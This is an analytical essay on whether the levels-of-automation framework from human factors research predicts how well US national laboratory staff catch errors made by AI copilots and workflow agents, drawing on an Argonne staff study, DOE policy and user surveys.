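# Do levels of automation predict how well laboratory staff monitor AI copilots and workflow agents?

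## The two kinds of AI tool and the levels-of-automation framework

Staff at the US national laboratories use language models in two ways, as copilots and as workflow agents. A scientist using a copilot pastes a paragraph from a quarterly report into a chatbot and asks for a clearer version. She reads the result, sees that "may reduce" has become "reduces", and restores "may". Her colleague gives an agent a folder of raw instrument files and two lines of instruction. The agent writes code, drops the files that fail its checks, subtracts a background signal, fits a curve, and returns a finished plot for him to look at.

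The chatbot is a copilot, an AI tool that works with a person in conversation, and the person uses or rejects each piece of output immediately. The colleague has a workflow agent, an AI system that carries out a multi-step task mostly on its own and returns the result. A study of staff at Argonne National Laboratory describes both kinds of use. The copilot's mistake was visible in a sentence whose meaning the scientist already knew. If the agent dropped the wrong files, it did so several steps before making the plot, and the plot may still look fine.

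Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has a framework for such differences. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set it out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which classifies automation by which part of a task a machine performs and how much of that part. Their framework may accurately describe the difference between the two scientists' situations and still not predict which of them will catch the machine's errors.

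Describing how well people catch an AI's errors takes two measures, the catch rate and the residual error. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the person finds before they matter. Residual error is the number of errors left after checking, per task or per run, and equals the number the AI made multiplied by one minus the catch rate. Suppose a copilot makes ten errors in a batch of work and its user finds nine, while an agent makes two errors in a comparable batch and its user finds one. The catch rates are 90% and 50%, but each user is left with one error. A theory of human monitoring applies to the catch rate, while residual error also depends on how many errors the AI makes.

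### Supervisory control

The levels-of-automation framework grew out of work on undersea machines. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine that lets a person see and handle things in a place too deep or dangerous to visit. By the 1970s, divers were nearing the limits of depth and skill. Many undersea jobs differed each time, which ruled out fixed automation, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could manage alone. Sheridan and Verplank's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology favoured adding a modest computer to the teleoperator so that it could handle short stretches of work by itself while a person did the planning.

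This arrangement is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it act and steps in when needed. One example is a manipulator system that was under construction in the same laboratory. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, set the grip strength and recorded a half turn. After each turn the arm tugged outward, and it repeated the turn until the tug met less than a set force, which meant the nut was free. The operator then got control back. The operator had put together every step of this routine and knew the test that ended it. At any moment, the operator could take over by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick.

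Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with an office. A supervisor gives general directions, and staff translate them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the supervisor. The more intelligent the staff, the less involved the supervisor needs to be. They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: plan the task, instruct the computer, monitor it and make small adjustments, intervene where the automatic control falls short, and learn from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting alternate at very short intervals. Interventions lead to new instructions over a longer timescale, and lessons feed into planning over a still longer one.

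Sheridan and Hennessy also give the term a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, the computer "closes the loop": it senses the effect of its own actions and responds to new information with only blanket authority from the supervisor. In the loose sense, it only turns raw data into a summarized display, or a brief command into detailed actions, without immediate feedback. In both cases the person sees and acts through the computer, and so may not know which is happening. Sheridan and Hennessy accept that a supervisor cannot follow every event in such a system. They want a good design to supply the information a decision needs and no more, and to alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures. Monitoring in their account therefore depends heavily on the machine's own reports.

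### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's lasting contribution was a scale of levels of automation, which describes how much of a function the machine performs, from fully manual to fully automatic. The wording has varied over the years, and the levels below paraphrase the version that Parasuraman and colleagues printed in 2000.

1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
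2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one alternative.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts automatically.
7. The computer acts automatically and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if the person asks.
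9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts on its own, ignoring the person.

Some of these steps matter more than others. Up to level 4, the computer only advises, and nothing happens unless the person acts. At level 5, the computer can act, but only once the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person stops it, so the action goes ahead even if the person is away. From level 7 upward, the person can respond only after the computer has acted, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what information the person receives.

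At the top of the scale, people cannot correct an automated action because they never learn of it. The implications for catching errors are less clear at lower levels. Someone who receives a single suggestion might examine it closely because there is only one thing to read, or might accept it with less thought than a choice among three would have required. The order of the levels does not show which is more likely. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. Critics have added that a single scale can represent only cases where more automation means less human control.

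### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number also doesn't show what kind of work the machine has taken over. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) distinguished three dimensions of automation: acquiring and integrating information, selecting decisions and actions, and implementing actions. It applied the ten-level scale only to the second. Two years later, Parasuraman and colleagues split the first dimension in two, which gave the four stages that human factors researchers still use. The stage of automation is the function that the machine performs.

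Air traffic control illustrates the four stages. Information acquisition means gathering data, as when radar detects aircraft and a computer tracks them. Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data, as when software projects two flight paths and finds that they cross. Decision and action selection means choosing a response, such as having one of the aircraft descend. Action implementation means carrying out the response, for instance by sending the new altitude to the autopilot. Each stage has its own level of automation, so describing a system takes four values. A conflict alert that tracks aircraft and projects their paths, but leaves the controller to choose and carry out the response, is high on the first two stages and low on the last two.

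Separating the stages helps in tracing errors, because an error at one stage can show up at another. In its 2003 standard for automation design, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes a system that predicts conflicts from two kinds of radar. A false prediction could come from either radar or from the algorithm that combines them, but the controller sees the same wrong alert in each case. The FAA therefore asks for a way to check a system's inputs and settings, and says that users must be able to tell a setup mistake from bad input data.

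Parasuraman and colleagues meant the four stages to help a designer decide which functions to automate and how far. The designer picks a stage and a provisional level, then judges the choice by its effects on the person's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss. Next, the designer considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. If the design does badly on any of these criteria, the designer changes the level and tries again. The order of the criteria reflects the paper's main premise, that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can create new coordination work.

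Workload shows why the effects on the person need separate study. Automation is usually meant to reduce workload, but the FAA standard warns that the reduction can come at the wrong time. An autopilot relieves the pilot during the cruise, when there is already little to do. Poorly designed cockpit automation can add work during take-off and landing, when the pilot is already busy. The FAA advises designers to avoid making workload either too low or too high.

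### What automation can do to the person

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. An air traffic controller who has it sees two aircraft on the screen, realises that they are at the same altitude on crossing paths, and expects them to meet in four minutes. Researchers can measure the three parts separately. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Functions* describes a measure of this kind, developed using a simulation of the airspace around an airport that could automate any one of the four stages. The aim was to use measurements of the controller's awareness to decide when the computer should take over work or hand it back.

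The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when a person's awareness and skill decay because the machine does the work, leaving them slow to notice or repair an automation failure. For example, a pilot who has watched the autopilot fly for three hours might need half a minute after it disconnects to work out why the aircraft is banking. The FAA standard states that awareness of a system's state "cannot be sustained passively" and requires designers to give users meaningful tasks at every level of automation. It also warns that tending the automation can itself take a person out of the loop, because managing the machine's settings draws attention away from the minute-to-minute work.

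Complacency means checking automation less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A technician is complacent if, after a month of good results, they stop comparing an automatic analyser with reference samples even though it is known to drift. Infrequent checking alone does not prove complacency, because it may be a sensible use of time when the tool rarely fails and the work matters little. To call a user complacent, a researcher has to know how often the tool is wrong and how serious its errors are.

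Much of this depends on trust. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its real merits. An operator who trusts a system too little spends extra time checking low-level functions and at some point would do better to work by hand. They also cite a 1982 finding by Wood that fairly inexperienced operators may hand a task to a computer algorithm even when evidence in front of them shows that they would do it faster and better themselves. The FAA standard says that higher trust "is not always better" because the user may overlook the automation's mistakes.

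Automation bias differs from complacency, though the two often occur together. It means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a pharmacist might dispense a wrong dose because the software recommended it, or overlook a dangerous drug combination because no warning appeared. Complacency concerns how often a person looks at the output, whereas automation bias can affect someone who is looking straight at it, so requiring staff to review everything would not eliminate it.

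To compare whole systems, researchers later combined stage and level into a single rank, the degree of automation, in which later stages and higher levels count as more. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared two systems that can be ranked this way. In the partly automated condition, the computer located and identified a target, and the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. Under full automation the computer controlled the release too, so that condition ranks higher. Responses on a monitoring task were faster under partial automation than under full automation. This is only one result, and it concerns response speed rather than the share of errors found. Some pairs of systems also have no obvious order, such as a tool that does a great deal at an early stage and one that does a little at a late stage.

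The best-known prediction that uses this rank is the lumberjack effect, which is that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. It is named after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The evidence comes mainly from experiments with operators of conventional automation. Some of those experiments measure return-to-manual performance, which is how well a person does the task by hand after the automation breaks down completely, as when an air traffic controller has to keep aircraft apart after the conflict-detection software has failed. This is a poor stand-in for catching errors, because a scientist knows there is a problem when an agent crashes but has to suspect one when it returns a wrong plot.

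### From guiding design to forecasting errors

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding what to automate and to what extent. Forecasting how often staff will catch errors made by language-model tools is a more demanding use. A designer comparing two versions of a cockpit display may only need to know which is likely to leave the pilot less aware, but a laboratory that wants to know how many wrong plots will reach publication needs a number. The levels do not provide one because they only rank degrees of automation. Nothing in the scale implies that moving from level 4 to level 5 reduces vigilance as much as moving from 6 to 7, or that either step reduces it equally for a report paragraph and a detector calibration.

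In the framework, designers consider reliability second, after the effects on the person. But the number of errors that remain after checking depends on both the tool's error rate and the share of errors the user misses, so an agent that seldom errs can leave fewer errors than a copilot whose user checks more carefully. The framework is also meant for designers who set the levels of automation before a system goes into service. In a laboratory, the user often sets them by choosing which tool to open on a given afternoon, and people may well pick the agent for exactly the work they least want to look at.

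People who applied this research to real equipment did not rely on levels alone. The FAA standard requires tests of automation both in normal operation and in failure, and tests with representative users in a realistic setting before the system is used. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded in 1984 that no single or simple model of supervisory control was yet appropriate. Both positions are compatible with using the framework to guide design, but they suggest that using it to forecast is an extension that needs support from data.

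The most direct data would come from people who do the same task with a copilot and with a workflow agent, where the researchers know how many errors each tool made. Outside an experiment, the error count is the harder condition to meet, because a record of scientists' corrections to an agent's output includes only the errors they caught, and calculating a catch rate also requires counting the errors they missed.

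## What staff at a national laboratory report about their use of AI

The division of laboratory AI use into copilots and workflow agents comes from a study at Argonne National Laboratory, a research centre near Chicago with several thousand employees. In *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025) surveyed and interviewed staff in 2024 and tracked the use of Argo, the laboratory's own chatbot, to learn what people did with language models and what worried them. The cases they collected show what there was to check and who would have had to check it, but the study did not set out to examine how well people did so.

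### Argo and its early users

Argonne opened Argo, a chatbot like ChatGPT, to all staff in January 2024. Staff could use it in a browser or call the model from their own programs. Argo ran on a private copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and shared no data with OpenAI. It also kept no copy of the conversations, which suited staff who worried about privacy but means that nobody can go back and count the model's mistakes. For January to August, Wagman and colleagues had only the user's name and division, the time, the settings, and the length of each query and reply.

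Fewer than 10% of Argonne's employees used Argo in any month of that period. The number of users rose by an average of 19.2% a month after the launch month. The science divisions had on average 26% more users than operations, which covers work such as finance, safety, IT and building maintenance. These records don't cover the use of outside tools, and more survey respondents had tried ChatGPT (82%) than Argo (67%).

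The survey ran from April to June 2024 and produced 66 usable responses, split about evenly between science and operations. Twenty-two respondents also gave half-hour interviews. Wagman and colleagues recruited participants through mailing lists and laboratory presentations and could not legally pay them, so staff already interested in AI were probably the most likely to take part. They acknowledge that their participants tended to be early adopters. Even so, only 28.8% agreed that language models had become essential to their workflow.

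Wagman and colleagues, not the staff they studied, divided uses of AI into copilots and workflow agents. Participants rarely said "copilot", and the researchers state that they imposed the term to organise their findings. Their survey listed 15 tasks and asked how often people used language models for each. The researchers later assigned some of these tasks to workflow agents, including analysing data, which 43% had tried, merging or cleaning data (35%) and making figures (27%). But a scientist who pastes a table into a chat window and asks about a trend would give the same answer as one with an automated pipeline. In written answers, 27% of respondents mentioned workflow automation, but one of the questions had asked what uses they could envision. The survey therefore can't show how many people at Argonne had a working agent in 2024.

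### Text that users could check, and summaries they could not

Most current copilot use was writing in a standard form, such as emails, internal reports and code. People usually had the content already and wanted help with tone or layout. A senior IT employee would give the copilot a paragraph and ask for a more formal or friendlier version. One scientist had the AI write certain emails to keep his "emotional outrage" out of them. A senior operations employee said she gave the system an incident debriefing and asked for a report, and she thought it "did a really nice job".

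In these cases the user knows roughly what the text should say before reading it, so Wagman and colleagues describe such writing as easy for staff to verify. *How generative artificial intelligence is changing work at a national laboratory*, from Argonne National Laboratory's press office, likewise reports that employees mostly kept to tasks where they could easily check the AI's work. This finding is about which tasks people chose, not how carefully they checked the output. Someone can have everything needed to check a report and still skim it, especially if it is the kind the operations employee didn't want to write ("Who wants to write these things, right?").

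Scientists wanted AI to summarize the literature but did not trust it to do so accurately. One called literature reviews "hugely time intensive" and hoped for a tool that would reduce each paper to a few bullet points. Another wanted a weekly digest of his field. They held back because language models hallucinate, producing false statements, including invented citations, in the same confident tone as true ones. Checking whether a summary has left out a failed experiment also requires reading the paper, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

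Despite this reluctance, about 60% of survey respondents had at least tried summarizing literature with a language model. One operations manager said her team had used Argo to help identify themes in 313 staff responses about a safety incident. If Argo had missed a theme, the list it returned would have looked just as complete.

### Instrument checks, image reconstruction and the "AI scientist"

The clearest example of an agent in operations came from a safety specialist whose group checks its instruments every morning. Much of the software for these checks takes 1960s-style scripted inputs and has no convenient graphical interface. He built an application where he selects a chemical element and some parameters and clicks "run", and a language model then generates a Python script that controls the old programs. He had no formal training in software engineering, so he also used a language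 model to help write the application, and he had it working in a couple of days.

He presumably knows what a sound instrument check looks like, but he is less able to find a fault in the code, and some faults would not show in the result. For example, if the script sent yesterday's parameters to the old software, the instrument might still appear to pass. Wagman and colleagues do not report how he tested the application.

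On the science side, a data scientist worked with a team that does lensless imaging, which records how light or X-rays scatter from a sample and uses an algorithm to reconstruct the image. Experts have to tune the algorithm's parameters to get good reconstructions. The data scientist's script had more than 20 parameters, and he kept forgetting what he had named them. He set up a language model to turn plain-language instructions into analysis code, which "directly feeds to the computer for actual data analysis". The model lacked enough detail about his techniques, so he also gave it text files summarizing his experience and added to them as he worked through new data.

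A scientist manager on the team compared the goal to editing a photograph. The researcher would ask for a sharper image and leave the parameters to the model. The comparison illustrates the convenience but is less helpful for understanding how the researcher would check the result. Someone editing a photograph of a friend can see whether the face still looks right, but a researcher reconstructing an unfamiliar sample may have nothing to compare the image with.

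The data scientist and one colleague were the workflow's main users, but he thought it was "actually more useful to inexperienced users". Other participants said that language models were reliable enough for technical information only if the user was an expert who could spot falsehoods. If both views are right, the people who gain most from the workflow are the least able to notice when it picks a bad parameter. Novices could still be suitable users, because the data scientist's notes may prevent many of the mistakes they would make when tuning 20 parameters by hand.

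Two participants also described a more ambitious project, an "AI scientist" that would generate hypotheses, test them in simulations and revise them in a loop with minimal human intervention. One of them, a software engineer, saw it as a way to guide researchers through search spaces too large to explore by guesswork. In 2024 the project was still an aspiration. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which funds Argonne, has since asked for related tools under its Genesis Mission, a programme applying AI to energy and national security. One of the programme's challenges is to develop agentic workflows that plan experiments and steer them in real time, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

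### Worry about other people's overreliance

In written answers, 44% of respondents raised concerns about reliability and 21% about overreliance, by which they meant people trusting the output too much or using it where they should not. Privacy and security came up in 42% of responses, academic publishing in 20% and job losses in 5%. The survey asked open questions, so these figures count people who mentioned a concern unprompted. The 79% who did not mention overreliance may have considered it unimportant or written about something else.

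Participants who felt they understood how generative AI works did not worry about overrelying on it themselves, but they did worry about colleagues who might not understand it. One respondent had seen "very smart researchers" use a language model as a search engine to verify information.

They may have been right, since early adopters could well know more than their colleagues about how these tools fail, but the study did not test this. A person who sees overreliance as a problem for others has little reason to add a check. Such confidence also limits what a laboratory can learn by asking staff, because those who check carefully and those who wrongly believe they do would both report no problem.

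The study did not measure how staff checked AI output or whether they caught errors. The questionnaire had no item on checking, and the closest interview questions were about what goes wrong when a language model fails at a task and whether the person had come across any "surprising or weird results". Wagman and colleagues coded the answers about weird results but left them out of the paper because they did not fit the research questions. Those answers would have covered only the errors that people noticed.

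The study is best read as a baseline for 2024. Argo offered only GPT-3.5 while the researchers were collecting data, and some staff already preferred outside tools because their models were better. Some complaints about reliability would probably be milder now. It is harder to guess how better models would affect checking, because users who see fewer errors may also look for them less.

### What the laboratories have added since

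By spring 2025, almost 1,600 employees had attended Argonne's training sessions on generative AI, which introduce Argo and give guidance on appropriate use. In a seminar notice that October, Argonne National Laboratory (2025) described Argo's move from a chat interface towards a general AI service that staff can build into their own applications, and reported growing use in both science and operations. The notice lists "balancing AI agent autonomy with compliance and ethical requirements" among the remaining challenges.

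Students at the University of Chicago had meanwhile been adding simple agents to Argo. The UChicago Data Science Clinic's reason for the first project, in autumn 2024, was that Argo sometimes gave incomplete or irrelevant answers. In spring 2025 a Clinic team built a literature review generator, which takes uploaded documents and a research question and returns a summary with an introduction, findings, research gaps and a conclusion. Within about a year, Argonne had a prototype close to the kind of tool its scientists had wanted but not trusted. Users can check the findings against the documents they uploaded. The gaps are harder to check, because recognising a false one requires knowing what others have already published.

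The software company Ask Sage announced in August 2025 that Argonne had also adopted its platform, which offers more than 25 language models and agents set up for particular roles.

Other laboratories are also adopting AI tools. Sandia Lab News, the staff newspaper of Sandia National Laboratories, reports that leaders there made AI an investment area for the 2026 fiscal year to help teams bring AI workflows into "mission-critical work", with a plan that includes a chat tool, SandiaAI Chat. *DOE National Labs Launch New AI Tools for Operational Efficiency* (GovCIO Media & Research) reports that, according to a member of the AiVA team at Idaho National Laboratory, staff took up the AI tool without any promotion and pressed for newer models. In May 2026 the DOE announced an agreement for the company Reflection AI to provide an open-source platform to support all 17 national laboratories (Bordoloi,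 2026, *DOE Expands Genesis Mission With Reflection AI Partnership to Accelerate Scientific Discovery*). These reports are good evidence that staff want the tools and that managers are supplying them, but they don't show how closely anyone reads the output.

Rules for human review have developed more slowly. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) has proposed a process modelled on institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on human subjects. Reviewers would assess generative AI projects against ethical principles such as transparency and accountability, and new users would receive training. This kind of review could stop a badly conceived project but would not catch a wrong number in a particular plot.

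The U.S. Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses everyday use more directly. The department approved this policy in December 2025 and amended it the following month. The policy gives users "ultimate responsibility" for the accuracy of any AI output they rely on and requires them to check facts, logic and context to a degree that matches the risks and the intended use. The department also gave itself six months to establish requirements for mandatory training, which must cover how to identify hallucinations.

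One question an Argonne scientist put to the researchers was who would be responsible for an error in a paper if a chatbot had written the text. The U.S. Department of Energy's policy holds the user responsible, but it does not apply to generative AI used to carry out basic or applied research, and it leaves contractors under existing rules. Private organisations run the national laboratories under contract to the government, so the Argonne data scientist's image reconstruction would appear to fall outside the policy on both counts. The policy would cover a federal employee's AI-drafted report. The original December text also covered one kind of research, the development of AI applications for national use, such as the Genesis Mission, but the January amendment removed that exception.

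Even where the policy applies, it does not distinguish between a chatbot's reply and an agent's finished analysis. Matching the check to the risk is a sensible rule for an email, but to apply it to an analysis with ten hidden steps, the user first has to know which steps are likely to go wrong.

### How people say they check

Surveys outside the national laboratories have asked people directly whether they check AI output. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they did so at least some of the time, a category that covers both a person who checks nearly every answer and one who looked something up last month.

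A 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked 319 knowledge workers about specific pieces of work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical evaluation of its output, while those who were more confident in their own ability at the task reported more. Participants also said their effort shifted from producing work to verifying and integrating the AI's output. As Kelley and colleagues note, participants checked output against cited or independent sources and named lack of time as one obstacle to thinking critically.

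The link between confidence and scrutiny may reflect complacency. It could also arise if people trust the AI most on easy jobs, where it seldom errs and a light check is enough. A survey of users doesn't measure the AI's error rates, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, adapted the same format for scientists who write code. In summer 2025 they collected 527 accounts in which a researcher described one recent task, how the AI helped, and how the researcher decided the result was acceptable. The table gives the share of the 506 classifiable accounts that mentioned each kind of check. Many mentioned more than one.

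| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Using automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

Running code reveals errors that stop the program, but it may not reveal a filter that silently drops the wrong rows. Some respondents checked for such errors by trying the code on small datasets where they already knew the answer. Others said they did less, including one who said of code from a long session that "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". If that habit is common, staff may read little of what agents produce, because it tends to be long and complicated from the start.

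Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation had no reliable relation to which checks they reported or how many. It correlated modestly with their confidence in the AI (r = 0.33) and in doing the task alone (r = 0.30). Asking staff whether they would catch an AI's mistakes would therefore tell a laboratory more about their trust in the AI and in themselves than about how they check its work. Confidence was higher for making plots, averaging 4.32 out of 5 against 4.07 for other tasks, and one respondent called such work "literally visually validated". Looking at a plot can show whether its axis labels are right, but can hardly show whether it was made from the right data files.

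These figures also have limits as evidence about laboratory staff. Only 12 of the 506 respondents worked at a national laboratory, and nearly 94% were in higher education. Most named ChatGPT as their main tool, while 1.4% named Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, so the answers mainly describe copilots. O'Brien and colleagues also counted only what respondents wrote down. In the same survey, 28.7% said they regularly used unit tests, small automated checks on parts of a program, and some of them may have tested the AI's code without mentioning it.

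Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, surveyed staff at the Fraunhofer Society, a German research organisation that was piloting Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. They received 106 responses in late 2024 and 90 in spring 2025. Staff answered on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Scientists at first rated the quality of the output lower than administrative staff did (0.26 against 0.88). By spring the gap had narrowed (0.73 against 0.92) and was no longer statistically significant. Both groups disagreed that wrong output had caused harm, with averages between −2.3 and −2.5 in both surveys.

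Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the low harm ratings reflect either a basic trust that use is under control or established routines for checking. These explanations have opposite implications for monitoring, since trust can replace checking. Wrong output may also have done some damage that nobody traced back to the assistant. If most of the errors were in minor emails, staff could have given these ratings whether they caught 95% of the errors or 20%.

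Self-reports cannot measure the share of errors that staff catch, but they are more reliable about which work people hand over and what they think counts as a check. Staff at Argonne reported giving the copilot text they already understood and building agents for instrument scripts and image reconstruction. This difference in tasks would complicate any later comparison of copilots and agents in everyday use. If staff caught more of the copilot's errors, the reason might be the agents' higher automation, or it might be that a clumsy email is easier to spot than a badly chosen parameter.

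## What the framework predicts for copilots and agents

The levels-of-automation framework can't predict anything about Argonne's tools until they are placed in it, so the table places four of the cases that Wagman and colleagues collected. The ten-level scale suits only the last two of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, so the table rates the first two only as "low" or "high". The entries are judgements based on short descriptions of each tool, and some are open to dispute.

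| Case | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email drafting (copilot) | Low: the user supplies the content | Low | Level 4: one suggested draft | Level 1: the user sends it |
| Literature summary (copilot) | Low if the user uploads the papers, high if the tool finds them | High | Level 1: the user decides what to do next | Level 1 |
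| AI-written instrument checks (agent) | High, through older software | Unclear | Level 7: the model writes the commands | Level 7: the script runs |
| Automated data analysis (agent) | Low: the user supplies the data | High | Low if the user names each setting, high if the model picks it | Level 7: the code runs |

The safety specialist clicks "run" to start the instrument checks before the model has written its script. The click resembles a level 5 approval, but he is approving only the purpose of the checks, and the tool then sends the commands to the old software without asking him again. That puts the tool at level 7 if it always shows him what it did, and at level 8 or 9 if it doesn't.

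Under the framework, email drafting belongs to a later stage than literature summary because a draft suggests specific wording, so the copilot has made a choice on the user's behalf. A summary of ten papers only condenses information, and the scientist still has to decide what to do about it.

The framework's prediction depends on whose task the stages describe. For a physicist who wants to know what a sample looks like, the whole image-reconstruction workflow is information analysis, and choosing an action begins when she decides what to measure next. For the data scientist who used to set more than 20 parameters by hand, picking a parameter is already a choice of action. The table follows the data scientist's reading because it classifies the task that the person handed over. Someone could reasonably prefer the physicist's reading, and would then expect much less trouble from the same software.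 This ambiguity rarely arises in air traffic control, where an action moves an aircraft, but it does in data analysis because nearly every action produces more information.

We can't infer the stage of automation from the label "workflow agent" either. One Argonne manager was overseeing a multi-year upgrade of a major experiment, and slides from daily safety talks showed which teams would work where. He wanted an agent to turn the slides into a Gantt chart, a timeline of each team's tasks, so he could compare it with the original plan. The agent would process many documents on its own but leave every decision to him.

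### One agent at several levels

An agent that asks permission before each action is near level 5, but switching to automatic approval, which can take one line of configuration, moves it to level 7 or above. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, in which one parameter can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never". Under "always", the agent seeks a person's input after every step. If the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay, which is close to level 6, where the person has a limited time to object. Under "never", the agent runs without waiting for human input once it has started.

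Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ in what the person gets to see, which is hard to establish even from the code. Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications for the study and judged that in seven the agents never consult the user. All ten kept at least a log, but a log that helps a developer find bugs may not help the person waiting for the result. The researchers' agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) was 0.65 for how the agents involved people and 0.47 for what users could observe.

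Some applications are at several levels at once, such as when one sub-agent talks to the user while others execute tasks in the background without asking anybody. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that requests approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that requests it at every mouse click. The ten levels don't distinguish these agents, because both are at level 5 when they request approval, even though they differ in how much happens between requests.

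Where users control the approval setting, the level can change within a session. A scientist might approve an agent's commands one by one for twenty minutes, tire of it, and let the agent run without approval. The level has then gone from 5 to 7, although the tool and task are the same. Human factors researchers have long studied automation whose share of the work changes during use. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes it as the sharing and trading of control, and contrasts it with older strategies such as automating every function that can be automated.

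A study that records only which product people used therefore doesn't show the level of automation at which they used it. Recording the setting would help only partly, because people's choice of setting may depend on the task. If they turn prompts off mainly when work is going well, the sessions without prompts will contain easier tasks and fewer errors, so comparing them with the other sessions will mix the effect of the level with the effect of the task.

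### Pairs that the ranking cannot order

Degree of automation combines stage and level into a single rank. It works well for comparing two systems when one system's level is at least as high as the other's at every stage. The image-reconstruction agent therefore ranks above the email copilot when the agent picks its own parameters.

The rule fails when one system has a high level at an early stage and the other has a low level at a late stage, because either could be called the more automated. A copilot that finds and summarizes papers is highly automated at the first two stages but leaves all decisions to the scientist. An agent that tidies a shared folder and asks before moving each file gathers and analyzes little information but reaches level 5 for actions.

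Scoring the stages doesn't settle which tool is more automated overall. If the literature copilot scores 8, 8, 1 and 1 and the tidying agent scores 2, 2, 5 and 5, the copilot has the higher total, 18 to 14. If later stages count for more, with the four scores multiplied by 1, 2, 3 and 4, the agent has the higher total, 41 to 31. Because the levels are only ranks, the framework gives no basis for choosing one set of weights over another. Experiments haven't settled the matter either, as none of the 18 that researchers later pooled to study degree of automation included a pair of this kind.

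Email drafting and literature summary are another such pair if the tool finds the papers itself, or even if it only analyses them more heavily than it analyses an email. More than half of the Argonne respondents had tried each of these tasks, so the problem arises in common uses.

Christopher Wickens, who devised the framework with Parasuraman and Sheridan, responds in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) to similar doubts raised by the researcher David Kaber about the framework's usefulness in design. He argues that both simplifying and elaborating the model can address some of these doubts. For language-model tools, one workable simplification is to replace the full ranking with a single distinction between tools that inform a person and tools that choose for them.

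### Where catch rates should fall

The framework predicts that staff will catch a smaller share of a tool's errors once it starts choosing actions, which a laboratory could test. The proposed reason is that choosing actions keeps people familiar with the situation. A scientist who decides which files to exclude has to look at what is wrong with each, and may notice that a detector was badly calibrated. If an agent excludes the files, she no longer has that reason to inspect them. The supporting evidence comes from conventional automation, so applying it to language models' errors is a conjecture.

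A fair test would give two groups of technicians the same AI-written summary of an instrument's logs, including one false reading. One group would decide what to do next, while the other would also receive a recommended action based on the false reading. If the framework is right, fewer people in the second group will notice the error. Comparing ordinary emails with ordinary agent runs would be much less informative, because the two contain different mistakes.

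The levels also imply that users should catch fewer errors when they switch off approval prompts, because they then see a bad command only after it has run. This prediction could fail because people approve commands without reading them, or because they inspect the results just as carefully with or without prompts. Planting an error in a command that awaits approval would distinguish these explanations, since only people who read the command could catch the error before it runs.

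The lumberjack effect predicts that the same changes will improve results on runs where the agent makes no mistake. A laboratory that tracked only average output quality might therefore see steady improvement and not notice that staff were catching a smaller share of the agent's mistakes.

### The cost of checking as a rival predictor

A simpler idea is that people catch errors when outputs are easy to check. How easy this is depends on the time, knowledge and equipment someone needs to tell whether an output is right. Checking an email may take half a minute, while checking a literature summary may take several hours of reading. An image of an unfamiliar sample may need a second measurement by another method.

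The framework's boundary and the effort of checking both predict a low catch rate for image reconstruction, because the agent chooses the parameters and its output takes a lot of effort to check. Their predictions differ for literature summaries. Summarizing is early-stage automation, and the scientist still chooses what to do, so the framework's boundary predicts that she will catch a relatively large share of the errors, but the effort of checking predicts that she will catch few.

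The framework predicts that staff will miss more errors in emails than in summaries, because an email copilot suggests a choice of words, which puts it past the boundary where the framework expects monitoring to get worse. Judging by the effort of checking leads to the opposite prediction, since emails are easy to check. Argonne's staff already acted as if the second prediction were true, using copilots for text they could verify and distrusting the summaries. But that shows only what they expected, and their expectations may be wrong.

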